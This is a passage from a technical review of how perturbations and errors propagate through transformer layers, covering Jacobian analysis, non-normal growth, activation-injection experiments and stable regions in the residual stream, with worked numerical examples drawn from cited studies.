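The difference between two token vectors behaves much like a perturbation, so the same theory covers whether nearby tokens converge or diverge. *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers* (Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues, 2024) found that either can happen in a transformer with random weights, depending on the variance of the weights and the strength of the attention and MLP blocks relative to the skip path. In the ordered phase, the token vectors attract each other and collapse onto one line. In the chaotic phase, they repel each other and settle at equal angles. The paper derived one Lyapunov exponent for the angle between tokens and another for the gradients, and the two exponents before training were good predictors of the test loss after training. *Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe* (Alcalde, Geshkovski and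 Ruiz-Balet, 2026) reports that the developers of the OLMo 2 language models have since used some of the resulting scaling rules.

In Alekseev's calculation, with LayerNorm and a ReLU MLP, only the collapse occurs, and the cosine between any two tokens tends to 1. With tanh-like functions, the cosine settles below 1. The L2 distance between collapsing tokens still grows a little, because evenly spread attention adds the same vector to every token, which leaves the distance unchanged, and the MLP increases it slightly. The cosine rises because the part that the tokens share grows faster than their difference.

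### Shared directions across layers

Layers with random weights have unrelated singular vectors. If training lines them up, errors can grow much faster. Suppose each of 32 layers has a skip path and, besides that, responds to only one input direction v. It then adds a vector along an output direction u, a tenth as long as the part of the error along v. An error of size 1 starts along the first layer's v, and its size at the end depends on how the directions relate:

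| Directions | Size after 32 layers |
|---|---|
| Each layer has its own, unrelated to the others | 1.005 |
| All layers share v and u, and u is perpendicular to v | 3.4 |
| All layers share v and u, and u is the same as v | 21 |

When the layers' directions are unrelated, only the first layer responds to the error. When the layers share v and u is perpendicular to it, every layer responds to the original error but not to what earlier layers added, so the responses add up. When u equals v, each layer also responds to the earlier responses, and the error grows by a factor of 1.1 at each layer. If the layers instead responded equally to all directions, each with an unrelated output, the error would grow by a factor of only 1.17 in total, because the responses would mostly average out.

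In *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) looked for directions shared between layers in more than 30 open language models. (Their "block" is a whole layer.) They ran prompts from six benchmarks through each model and computed every layer's Jacobian without the skip path, taking one token's output with respect to that same token's input. They then rewrote each layer's Jacobian in terms of the top singular vectors of another layer. If the two layers share both input and output directions, the rewritten matrix has the singular values on its diagonal and entries near zero elsewhere.

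Only the trained models showed this diagonal pattern. In two Pythia models, which have saved training checkpoints, the alignment increased throughout training and became strongest between neighbouring layers. This alignment, which the team calls coupling, correlated with average benchmark scores across models (R² = 0.80).

That correlation is based on a single-number score, which can be high without any alignment. The score is 1 minus the mismatch between the rewritten matrix and the expected diagonal, with the mismatch usually divided by the sum of the singular values. Two layers with nothing in common would score about 0.68 with ten equal singular values and 0.95 with 400. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect how evenly the singular values are spread. The diagonal patterns do not depend on this score.

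The test also compares input directions only with input directions, and output directions only with output directions. Strong coupling is therefore compatible with errors that add up or multiply across layers. To explain exponential growth, Aubry and colleagues also assume that the input and output directions coincide. An error along a direction with singular value s then grows by a factor of (1 + s) per layer. The length of the residual stream vector grew exponentially in most of their trained models and changed in roughly equal steps in the untrained ones. This fits the assumption but is weak evidence about errors, which need not point in the same direction as the activation.

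Fernando and Guitchounts compared the top 64 output directions of each layer with the top 64 input directions of the next in Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, OLMo 3 7B from the Allen Institute for AI and Gemma 4 E4B from Google. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, unrelated sets of 64 directions have an overlap of 0.016. The average overlap was 0.016 in Llama and 0.032 in the trained OLMo. Without the skip paths, it was 0.019 in Llama and 0.060 in OLMo, where it peaked at 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14. So most layers do not strongly amplify what the previous layer has just written. Together with the coupling result, this suggests that errors add up rather than multiply, at least along the leading directions.

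However, the two teams computed different Jacobians, which limits the comparison. Aubry and colleagues kept the whole prompt. Fernando and Guitchounts took the activation of the last token in each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages and ran it through a copy of the layer with no other tokens present. An attention head with only one token to attend to always gives it a weight of 1, but in real text a head may put most of its weight on other tokens. The single-token Jacobians can therefore overstate how strongly a token's error acts on the same token through attention. They also leave out changes in the attention weights and errors that travel between tokens. Fernando and Guitchounts also averaged the 1,000 matrices at each layer before computing overlaps and eigenvalues.

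### Growth when every eigenvalue is below 1

An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the factor. If the eigenvectors are perpendicular to each other, the matrix is normal, and the sizes of its eigenvalues are also its singular values. Every error then shrinks at each step if all eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size. A non-normal matrix has eigenvectors that lean towards each other, or too few of them, and it can enlarge an error for many steps first. Take an error made up of two numbers, a and b, that changes at each layer as follows:

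a′ = 0.9a + 5b

b′ = 0.9b

The matrix has the rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9), and both of its eigenvalues are 0.9. At every step b shrinks by 10% and passes five times its value to a, which never passes anything back. An error that starts as (0, 1) becomes (5n × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, 0.9ⁿ) after n steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 32 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the error | 5.1 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 6.1 | 0.93 |

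Suppose every layer multiplies the error by the matrix [[0.9, 5], [0, 0.9]]. An error that starts as (0, 1) grows about 19-fold and drops below its original size only at layer 55. After 32 layers it is still six times its original size, although based on the eigenvalues alone, only 3% of it would be left. Its finite-time Lyapunov exponent after ten layers is +0.30 per layer, while the limit for infinite depth is −0.11. An error that starts as (1, 0) shrinks by 10% at every layer. The matrix's largest singular value is 5.16, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants only limits growth over ten layers to a factor of 13 million.

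Fernando and Guitchounts measured non-normality by the overlap between a layer's top input and output directions. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix, which is always normal. In Llama it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. The skip path accounts for much of this increase, since without it the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. The layer's response, which is the part of the Jacobian that excludes the skip path, falls from 96% of the size of the full Jacobian in the early layers to 52% in the late ones. If the response is on average perpendicular to the error, it is about 3.6 times as long as a random error in the early layers and 0.6 times as long near the end.

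In OLMo's starting checkpoint, which has random weights, the overlap was 0.95 in the middle layers and 0.98 in the late ones, because small random responses barely disturb the skip path. Training lowered it to 0.65 and 0.86. Gemma's Jacobians were the least normal of the three models', with an average overlap of 0.005 in the early layers and 0.06 in the middle ones.

About 98% of the eigenvalues in all the models came in complex pairs, and each pair corresponds to a plane that the layer both rotates and stretches. A matrix of width 4,096 filled with independent random numbers has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so almost 99% are complex. The high share is therefore weak evidence for Fernando and Guitchounts's view that trained transformers move information through rotations. The angle of rotation is more informative. In the untrained OLMo, nearly all eigenvalues lay close to 1,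 which means almost no rotation, and training spread them widely over the complex plane. A rotation does not change the size of an error, but it can turn it towards a direction that a later layer amplifies.

### The bottleneck across layers

The product of the Jacobians from one layer to the last gives the linear effect of an error at that layer on the final residual stream. Fernando and Guitchounts summarize this product by its effective rank, which measures how many directions the squared gain is spread over. If ten singular values were equal and the rest were zero, the effective rank would be 10. In Llama, the effective rank was 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers. In Gemma, it was 5.9 for all 42 layers. In OLMo, the effective rank of the full product was 326 before training and about 42 after.

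The paper concludes that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end, which is a stronger claim than effective rank supports. Suppose one direction has a gain of 1,000 and the other 4,095 have a gain of 1. The effective rank is then 1.06, even though no error shrinks. A low effective rank means that a few directions have far higher gains than the rest, but errors in the remaining directions may shrink, stay the same or grow.

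To find the cause of the bottleneck, the team split each averaged Jacobian into a part that holds the eigenvalues and a part that holds the non-normality, and rescaled only the non-normal part. Removing it raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45, and doubling it lowered the rank to 2.5. Removing it also raised the effective ranks of OLMo and Gemma by similar factors. Replacing it with random numbers of the same total size raised Llama's effective rank to 216, so the bottleneck depends on how training arranged the non-normal part, not on its size alone. The team tested only products of matrices and did not run the altered layers as a language model.

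Fernando and Guitchounts also cite a similar result by Golden (2025), who found that one to three directions dominate in Llama 3.2 3B. But Golden computed the matrices with every nonlinear function fixed at its value for the given text, so they reproduce the model's output without describing its response to an error. The agreement therefore supports the bottleneck only indirectly.

### The range over which a Jacobian holds

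For an error δ that is not tiny, the layer's true response differs from the Jacobian's linear prediction by a remainder, and Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, assume that near the starting activation this remainder is at most

½ L ‖δ‖²

where L measures how fast the Jacobian changes from one activation to the next. The linear part grows in proportion to ‖δ‖ and the remainder with its square. If the gain is 1 and L is 0.01, for example, the remainder can reach 5% of the linear part for an error of size 10 and 50% for an error of size 100. At the next layer the remainder acts like a fresh error in the recursion.

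The error size at which the Jacobian becomes inaccurate differs between the parts of a layer. Normalization is close to linear over a wide range. For an error perpendicular to the activation, its Jacobian overstates the change by 0.4% if the error is a tenth as long as the activation, by 9% if it is half as long and by 31% if it is equally long. The Jacobian of attention can become inaccurate at much smaller errors. For example, if a head puts 99% of its weight on one token and 1% on another, and an error raises the second token's score by 4.6, the Jacobian predicts a weight of about 5.5% for the second token, but the true weight is 50%. An error that is small relative to the whole residual stream can cause such a shift if it lies along a direction that the head uses to compute its scores.

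Skifstad and colleagues tested local linearity in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, by comparing Jacobians at different activations. At each layer they computed 50 Jacobians and compared their leading output directions, weighted by the singular values, on a scale from 0 to 1. For arbitrary prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts on a single concept, it was more even across layers, at around 0.5 in the middle. Since different prompts produce quite different activations, this suggests that the Jacobian keeps some of its structure even between distant activations.

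The score ignores the input directions, though. Two layers that write the same vector in response to two perpendicular errors would score 1, yet the Jacobian of one would be useless for predicting the other's response. A high score therefore shows that the output directions are similar, but not that a given error has the same gain at both activations.

The team also used the Jacobians to steer the model, pushing its activations towards a target at every layer. They estimated L from the remainders in sampled runs, and the predicted bound on the deviation held at every layer in ten test runs. But the sampled runs were similar to the test runs, and the controller kept the deviation from building up by correcting it at each layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the steering cut toxic continuations from 4.16% to 0.18%. A simpler controller with the same target and no Jacobians cut them to 0.80%, so most of the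 reduction did not depend on the linear model.

In an idealized transformer, a Jacobian can predict the effect of an error exactly up to a sharp limit and fail beyond it. Alcalde and colleagues study a transformer without MLPs in which attention is so concentrated that each token attends to only one token, possibly itself. Under their assumptions, the tokens fall into cells, each with one token at its corner, and every layer moves a token a fixed fraction of the way towards the corner of its cell. If the fraction is a tenth, an error of any size on a token inside a cell shrinks to 8% after 24 layers, as long as the token stays in its cell. An error that pushes the token across the boundary sends it to another corner, which cannot be predicted from the Jacobian at the original activation. The corner tokens do not move, so a small error on one of them stays at full size and also shifts the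 point that the other tokens in its cell approach. Trained models also have narrow zones of rapid change, where the Jacobian spikes.

### Random errors and errors along the top direction

The effective rank limits how much the direction of an error can matter. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, the largest singular value can be at most 64 times the typical gain of a random error, and only if a single direction has all the gain. An effective rank of 6.7 means that the largest singular value is at least about 25 times the typical gain. For OLMo, the same calculation gives a minimum ratio of about 10 after training and 3.5 before. These ratios apply to one token's error under the isolated Jacobians, and they don't show whether the typical gain is above or below 1.

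Most of the final error that a random error causes comes from the small part of it that lies along the few high-gain directions. So two unrelated random errors at the first layer of Llama should produce final errors that lie mostly in the same few directions. These should be much smaller than the final error from an equally large error along the top input direction. To have as large a linear effect as a vector along the top direction, a random vector must be at least 25 times as long. At that length, the remainder that the Jacobian leaves out can be 625 times as large, and the Jacobian may no longer predict the vector's effect.

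## Experiments that inject perturbations of known size

An injection experiment measures the effect of an error of any size, including errors too large for a Jacobian to predict their effects accurately. The experimenter runs a model on a text and stores its activations, then runs it on the same text again, adding a vector of known length to the residual stream at one layer and letting the remaining layers compute as usual. The difference between the two runs' activations at a later layer is the error there, and dividing its length by the length of the injected vector gives the gain up to that layer.

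### Choices that change the result

The experimenter has to choose a direction, a size, the token positions, a layer and a measure. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), which tests whether models can report changes to their own activations, specifies the first four in one rule. At a chosen layer, every token of a chosen sentence changes according to

h ← h + α · r · v

where v is a direction of length 1, r is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, and α is the strength. With α = 0.1, the relative error is 10% at any layer, whereas a vector of one fixed length would be a smaller relative error wherever the stream is longer. Attention in later layers also carries the change to tokens after the sentence, so measuring only the altered tokens misses part of the error.

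A perturbation of the same absolute size can have very different effects at different layers. In 72 test cases, *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) pushed a language model's disturbed activations towards the clean ones by the same length at each of six layers. The push improved the model's margin by 0.023 at layer 40, 0.155 at layer 50, 0.465 at layer 54 and 0.417 at layer 56. The direction from the disturbed to the clean activation also changes from layer to layer, so these pushes differ in more than depth.

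An error can seem to grow or fade depending on how it is measured. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a steering vector, which is added to activations to change a model's behaviour, and followed the error through later layers. The cosine similarity to the unaltered run returned towards 1, and the part of the error along the injected direction decayed exponentially. Since the skip path carries the vector forward at full size, later layers must have written against that direction. But measuring only the part along the injected direction leaves out everything else that the later layers wrote in response. If an error starts with length 10 along that direction and ends with 2 along it and 15 at right angles to it, the injected part has shrunk by 80% but the whole error has grown to length 15.1.

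Angles can mislead in a similar way. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) rotated the part of the activation that lies in a narrow subspace closely tied to the prediction. The rotation, made at an early layer, averaged 102° across ten models. Later layers partly corrected the angle, although on one set of prompts a deviation of up to about 30° remained in GPT-OSS 120B. The angle can shrink without the error shrinking. Suppose the rotated part has length 1, and later layers then add a vector of length 10 in the original direction. The angle falls from 102° to about 6°, but the length of the error stays at 1.55.

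### Errors of direction and errors of length

The L2 sizes of 123.8 and 38.9 in the first section come from *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, which compares two kinds of error. A length error stretches or shrinks an activation and keeps its direction. A direction error rotates it by a chosen angle towards a random perpendicular direction and keeps its length. For an activation of length 20, a length error of size 5 changes the length to 15 or 25, and a direction error of size 5 is a rotation of 14.4°. In both cases the altered activation is 5 away from the original.

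The main model was Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, and the text was 281 sentences from Wikipedia. The experiment perturbed all token positions at each of layers 8 to 15, where activations typically have a length of 15 to 25, and repeated this with five random seeds. With errors of size 5, the distance from the unaltered run developed as follows:

| Layer | Direction errors | Length errors |
|---|---|---|
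| 8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| 11 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| 15 | 35.9 | 12.7 |
| 20 | 78.4 | 26.2 |
| 23 (last) | 123.8 | 38.9 |

The errors in the last row are 24.8 and 7.8 times those in the first, but these ratios don't measure how much a single injected error grows, because each of the eight layers adds a new error. If the layers passed on errors unchanged, eight errors of size 5 in unrelated directions would add up to 14.1. The length errors are slightly below that at layer 15. The direction errors are far above it, which implies a gain of 1.1 to 1.4 per layer, provided that the random directions are new at every layer.

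The experiment adds no error after layer 15, and from there the two kinds of error grow at similar rates. Over the last eight layers, direction errors grow 3.4-fold (about 17% per layer) and length errors grow 3.1-fold (about 15% per layer). Most of the difference between them therefore arises in the layers where the experiment adds error.

The activations grow at comparable rates. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), the length of the residual stream, measured at five layers per model, grew 3.7-fold in a Pythia model, 3.1-fold in GPT-J and 8.8-fold in a Llama model, excluding the final layers. Dhor and Chen report growth per layer of 11% in GPT-2 small, 8% in Gemma-2-2B and 33% in Qwen3-8B. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), cited in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), observed that the length grows exponentially with depth in several models.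 The errors in Pythia-410M may therefore have grown no faster than the stream after layer 15, which would have left the relative error about the same. The experiment gives activation lengths only for layers 8 to 15, so this can't be confirmed from its data.

By layer 15, the direction errors are also too large to count as small perturbations. Two perpendicular vectors of length 25 are 35.4 apart, which is almost exactly the measured distance. From there on, the two activations may have little in common, and the distance between them grows just because both get longer. The factor of 24.8 is therefore weak evidence of what happens to a rounding error.

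The loss shows the effect of smaller errors. The unaltered model had a loss of 4.11, and the errors increased it by these amounts:

| Size of each error | Direction errors | Length errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.983 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 3.757 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 7.061 | 3.262 |
| 20 | 7.750 | 5.433 |

At size 1, direction errors do 42.9 times as much damage as length errors, but at size 20 they do only 1.4 times as much. The ratio falls because the damage from direction errors levels off. An increase of 7.75 brings the loss to about 11.9, which is worse than the loss of about 10.8 from guessing evenly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens.

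Direction errors of size 5 raised the loss five times as much as length errors of size 5, but length errors reduced accuracy more on a grammar test. The test used 200 pairs of sentences, such as "the dogs run" and "the dogs runs", and the model had to give a higher probability to the sentence in which verb and subject agree. It was right in 89.5% of pairs without injected errors, 87.9% with direction errors and 69.1% with length errors. Neither kind of error is therefore more harmful in general.

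The paper attributes the difference to attention and normalization. A rotated activation produces different queries and keys, so attention reads from the wrong tokens, whereas normalization absorbs part of a length error. In fact, normalization removes a pure length error entirely from the next sublayer's input, but the error remains on the skip path and later changes the stream's direction. Suppose the stream is (20, 0) and a length error shortens it to (15, 0). The next sublayer receives the same normalized input in both runs and writes the same update, say (0, 5). The results, (20, 5) and (15, 5), point 4.4° apart. A direct rotation of size 5 would have changed the original stream's direction by 14.4°.

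The experiment tested this explanation by repeating the perturbed runs with some outputs replaced by stored ones from the clean run. Replacing the attention outputs removed 28.4% of the loss increase from direction errors and 15.2% of the increase from length errors. Replacing the normalization outputs removed 13.7% and 29.9%, respectively. These results fit the explanation, but even the more effective replacement for each error type left about 70% of the loss increase, probably because the remaining damage travels through the MLPs and skip paths, which were not restored.

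The results also depend on the model. At size 2, the loss gap was 56.8 times in Pythia-1.4B, against 23.2 times in the smaller model. OPT-1.3B had a similar loss gap, but clean attention outputs helped more against length errors in that model. In TinyLlama-1.1B, length errors did about five times as much damage as direction errors. The paper suggests that RMSNorm, which TinyLlama uses in place of LayerNorm, may be the cause, but both discard the length of their input. Another possible cause is the scale of the activations. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* found a residual stream 4.8 to 20.1 times shorter in its Llama model than in Pythia and GPT-J. If TinyLlama's stream is similarly short, an error of size 2 is much larger relative to it.

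### The gain of each part of a layer

*Chaos in reason* breaks error growth down into contributions from attention, the MLP, normalization and the skip path. Its main model is a 28-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the larger R1, and results on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini were qualitatively the same. Jaca, Török and Benedek computed the exact Jacobian of each MLP and normalization layer. For attention, which links all tokens, they estimated only the Jacobian's largest singular value, by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Jacobian and its transpose until it settled on the most amplified direction.

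The largest singular value of the MLP is above 1 at every layer. The MLP's average squared gain is above 1 in all but the first few layers, and it rises towards the end of the network. A formula based on the sizes of the weight matrices and the average activity of the neurons matches this average well, though least closely in layers 2 and 3.

Attention's largest singular value is also above 1 at every layer and grows roughly as the square root of the number of tokens. Castin and colleagues saw this rate only on adversarial inputs, and saw a slower fourth-root rate on ordinary text. The entropy of the attention weights, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention, is between 0.4 and 0.8 of its maximum, so the heads in this model are not concentrated enough to protect the attention weights from errors.

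These values do not show that a whole layer enlarges errors. The MLP's Jacobian describes its response to the normalized input, and normalization first divides the error by the typical size of an entry in the stream. If the MLP has a typical gain of 2 and the stream's entries have a typical size of 5, the response is 0.4 times as long as the error. After the skip path adds the original error, the total is 7.7% larger than that error if the response is perpendicular to it, and about 4% smaller if the cosine between them is −0.3.

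The paper also followed a small, finite perturbation around a single token through whole layers. This is the error from the first section that grows early, levels off and then shrinks. In the level stretch, its size was proportional to that of the initial perturbation, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007. For the smallest perturbations, reducing the perturbation further no longer reduced the error, because the model stores its activations as 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.0005 apart between 0.5 and 1.

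In the last layers, the total error shrinks even though the MLPs' own gains are highest there. The paper attributes stability to normalization and the skip path, but in a pre-norm model an error shrinks in absolute size only if attention or MLP outputs counteract it. The paper suggests that the model is settling on a sharper next-token prediction in these layers, which is compatible with such counteraction but does not show that it happens.

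### Errors at early and late layers of a vision transformer

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and processes each patch as a token. Many also have a class token, which collects information from the patches and determines the predicted class. Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Later Is Better*, measured how strongly errors at different layers affect this token in DeiT-S, a 12-layer image classifier. They added a random vector a tenth as long as the activation to every patch token at one layer and left the class token alone. They then divided the relative change in the final class token by 0.1. The averages over 1,024 images were:

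| Images | Error in layers 1–4 | Error in layers 9–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Blur | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.23 |

Cha and colleagues call this quantity amplification, but all the averages are below 1. A 10% error in the patches at an early layer becomes a 6% error in the class token on clean images and up to 9.2% on corrupted ones. Errors from early layers have two to five times the effect of errors from late layers.

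They attribute the larger effect of early errors to the number of layers those errors pass through, each of which multiplies the error by another Jacobian. The effect then falls with injection depth, as long as the remaining layers do not on average shrink the error. They add that attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so it may be especially sensitive to unusual inputs, which could explain the higher early values on corrupted images. Part of the decline comes from the experiment's design, because patch errors can reach the class token only through attention in a later layer, so an error injected after the last layer has no effect. That zero is one of the four values in each late average, and without it the late average on clean images would be 0.33 instead of 0.25.

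The profile matters for methods that speed up vision transformers by removing tokens. Removing 16 of the 197 tokens at a single layer changed the output at least six times as much in layers 1–4 as in layers 9–12, for all five removal methods and four types of corruption. Cha and colleagues also compared full schedules with matched compute. The schedule that removed most tokens in late layers had a KL divergence of 0.029 from the unreduced model, compared with 0.085 for equal removal at every layer, and changed the predicted class for 10.8% of the images, compared with 19.1%. This is direct evidence that when many layers add errors, where the errors occur affects the total.

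The argument about the product of Jacobians also applies to language models, but the measured profile may not. A language model predicts the next token at every position, and the skip path carries an error at the last token straight to the output, so an error in a late layer can affect the prediction without attention moving it first. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, a push of fixed length had 20 times the effect at layer 54 as at layer 40. That experiment used directions towards a correct run instead of random ones, which may account for the difference. Cha and colleagues tested their schedule in a model that answers questions about images, where it improved accuracy by 0.24 percentage points, but the schedule removed tokens only in the image encoder.

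### Typos and other input noise

Errors can also enter through the input text. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), Labiosa, Buff and colleagues added six kinds of noise to school mathematics problems, including typos, errors typical of scanned text, random capitals and words replaced by homophones. They ran five language models on the clean and noisy versions. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens of a problem and computed the cosine divergence (1 minus the cosine) between the clean and noisy averages.

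In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the divergence started large and the middle layers removed part of it. By the final layer, 21–60% of the initial divergence was gone, depending on the model and the noise. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the divergence grew towards the output, and only 0–5% of the initial divergence was gone by the final layer. When the noise involved words that sound alike, however, 35–40% disappeared in these three models too. In Phi-3.5 and Mistral, the divergence changed across the layers in nearly the same way on two other benchmarks.

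The build-up was stronger in larger models of the same family. The average divergence in the last third of the layers was 1.59 times that in the first third in Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.90 times with 7 billion and 4.10 times with 14 billion. In Llama models, the ratio rose from 2.08 with 1 billion parameters to 5.29 with 8 billion. Two families are a small sample, and Labiosa and colleagues do not claim the pattern is universal.

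Cosine divergence can't be read as a gain. A gain compares the error with its initial size, but a typo has no fixed size and may split one token into several. The divergence also depends on the length of the residual stream vector and is roughly proportional to the square of the angle. In the first section's example with two numbers per activation, where the L2 distance doubled and the relative error halved, the divergence falls to a quarter, from 0.005 to 0.00125. Because of the square, the Qwen ratios of 1.59, 2.90 and 4.10 correspond to angles only about 1.3, 1.7 and 2.0 times as large.

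Averaging over tokens can also make an error seem to grow more than it does over the whole sequence. Suppose a typo causes an error of length 1 at one of 50 tokens, so that the average has an error of 0.02. If attention then gives each of the other 49 tokens an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the error of the average rises almost sixfold, to 0.118, while the length of the error over the whole sequence grows only from 1 to 1.22. Part of the build-up towards the output may therefore reflect errors spreading and lining up across tokens. Some of the difference is also legitimate, because a misspelt text is a different input.

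A model with a larger divergence can still keep more of its correct answers. On three further kinds of typing errors, the final divergence was 0.066 to 0.105 in Llama-3-8B and 0.016 to 0.023 in Phi-3.5, but Llama still solved 87–90% of the problems it had solved without noise, and Phi only 60–72%. In both models, restoring the clean activation at a single layer repaired the most failures when that layer was an early one, and the layers where it helped most tended to have a low divergence.

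### Whether the results conflict

Some of the apparent conflicts arise because the experiments vary different depths. Cha and colleagues varied the layer of the injection and measured the error at the output. Labiosa and colleagues always introduced the noise in the text and measured the difference at every layer. If errors in a 12-layer model grow by 10% per layer, an error introduced after layer 1 grows 2.9-fold by the output and one introduced after layer 9 only 1.3-fold, so early errors affect the output most. Any single error is also largest at the last layer. The same growth per layer can therefore explain both why errors build up towards the output and why early errors do the most harm.

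The two groups of models in the noise study are harder to reconcile because their results differ on the same inputs and the same measure. Models process noisy text differently, but cosine divergence does not show whether the layers of Phi-3.5 write updates that oppose the error or only increase the norm of the residual stream faster than the error grows.

Results for the last layers still conflict. The error's L2 size grew until the final layer in Pythia-410M but shrank there in the distilled Qwen model. Pythia received errors of 20–33% of the activation's length at every token and at eight layers, while the Qwen model received one perturbation small enough for a linear response. Large and small errors can behave differently even within one model, because there are plateaus where small changes hardly affect the output. The models also differ in their weights and type of normalization. Deciding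 between these explanations would require the same injection, at several sizes, in both models.

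## Experiments that interpolate between activations: stable regions

The injection experiments did not settle whether small and large errors behave differently within one model. Interpolation experiments test this by moving an activation in steps along a path and measuring the output at each step. The path usually runs from the activation the model produces on one text to the one it produces on another, so the error grows from zero to the full difference between the two.

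### The method

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, run a model on two prompts and record the residual stream after the first layer at the last token, which gives activation A for the first prompt and B for the second. They then rerun the first prompt with A replaced by A + α(B − A), for 50 evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. Each time, they measure how far the residual stream after the last layer has moved from its value at α = 0.

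In some pairs, the prompts differ only in the last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". The run with α = 1 then reproduces the second prompt's run exactly, because the earlier tokens are the same in both prompts and cannot attend to the last one. If the prompts are unrelated, α = 1 puts B after a text it does not belong to.

If the remaining layers were linear, the output would move evenly as α grows, and the plot would be a straight line. For many pairs, trained models instead produce a curve that is nearly flat, jumps somewhere in the middle and is nearly flat again. The flat stretches are plateaus and the jump is a boundary. A stable region is an area of activation space in which the outputs are nearly the same. *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026) formally defines a plateau as the connected set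 of activations around a given one that the network maps to within a distance r of the original output. Every continuous network, even one with random weights, has such a set around every activation, so the interesting questions are how large the set is and how fast the output changes at its edge.

Another way to plot the curve uses the relative distance

d = |x − A| / (|x − A| + |x − B|)

where x is the output at some step and A and B are now the outputs at the two ends of the path. It is 0 at one end, 1 at the other, and 0.5 wherever x is equally far from both. Janiak and colleagues divide |x − A| by |B − A| instead. The two measures agree while x stays on the line between the two outputs. But if the two outputs are 10 apart and x is 30 away from each, d is 0.5, as at an ordinary midpoint, while the other ratio is 3.

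Both measures divide by the distance between two texts' activations. As with relative error, an error of constant size therefore seems to shrink when that distance grows. A plateau can then appear even if no layer's output counteracted the error.

### Real and random activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, compared real activations with random ones drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the real ones. They ran GPT-2 small on ten-token sequences from OpenWebText and changed only the last token's activation after the first layer. From each starting point, they rotated the activation towards random directions, keeping its length constant, and measured the KL divergence of the output. For real activations, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. Random activations showed no such plateau.

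A 40° rotation moves an activation by 68% of its length, a very large error. The direction errors of size 5 in Pythia-410M were rotations of only about 14° and still nearly doubled the loss. But they affected every token at eight layers, while Heimersheim and Mendel changed one token at one layer.

Part of the flatness comes from using KL divergence as the measure, because it grows roughly with the square of a small error. In the first section's example with two equally likely tokens, an error of 1 in the log-odds caused a KL divergence of 0.12, but an error of 0.1 would cause only 0.00125. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) changed the activation just before the output layer, where no further transformer layers could create a plateau, and the KL divergence still produced a step-shaped curve. They therefore measured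 the L2 distance after the last layer, and the curves started with a straight slope, which varied from text to text, instead of a flat stretch. Real activations still had more pronounced plateaus than random ones, so the difference between them does not depend on KL divergence.

The straight start also fits the result for the distilled Qwen model in *Chaos in reason*, where the error in the middle layers was proportional to its initial size. An error inside a stable region does reach the output, with a gain that seems low but fairly constant.

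Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied larger and more recent models, including Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. They moved activations along circles around the origin, which keeps the length constant, and measured how fast the output changes with the angle. On a circle through two real activations, the speed was low near each of them and peaked in between. Synthetic activations with the same averages and a similar spread usually had no peak between them, so that both lay in one shared area of low speed. The height of the peak alone distinguished real from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model. (The AUROC is the probability that a random real pair has a higher peak than a random synthetic pair, so 0.5 would be guessing.)

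The speed at a single activation did not distinguish real from synthetic activations in these models, which seems to conflict with the result in GPT-2 small. But in Llama, Finlayson and colleagues measured the peaks over only a few middle layers, while Heimersheim and Mendel let the error pass through almost the whole network. In some tests, Finlayson and colleagues also removed the text before the token, leaving only a start marker, to isolate the effect of the MLPs.

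### Training and model size

To find out where stable regions come from, Janiak and colleagues interpolated between activations from 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token excerpts from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. With random weights, the median curve was close to a straight line. It became steeper in the middle during training, and this sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. Within each family, larger models had sharper curves.

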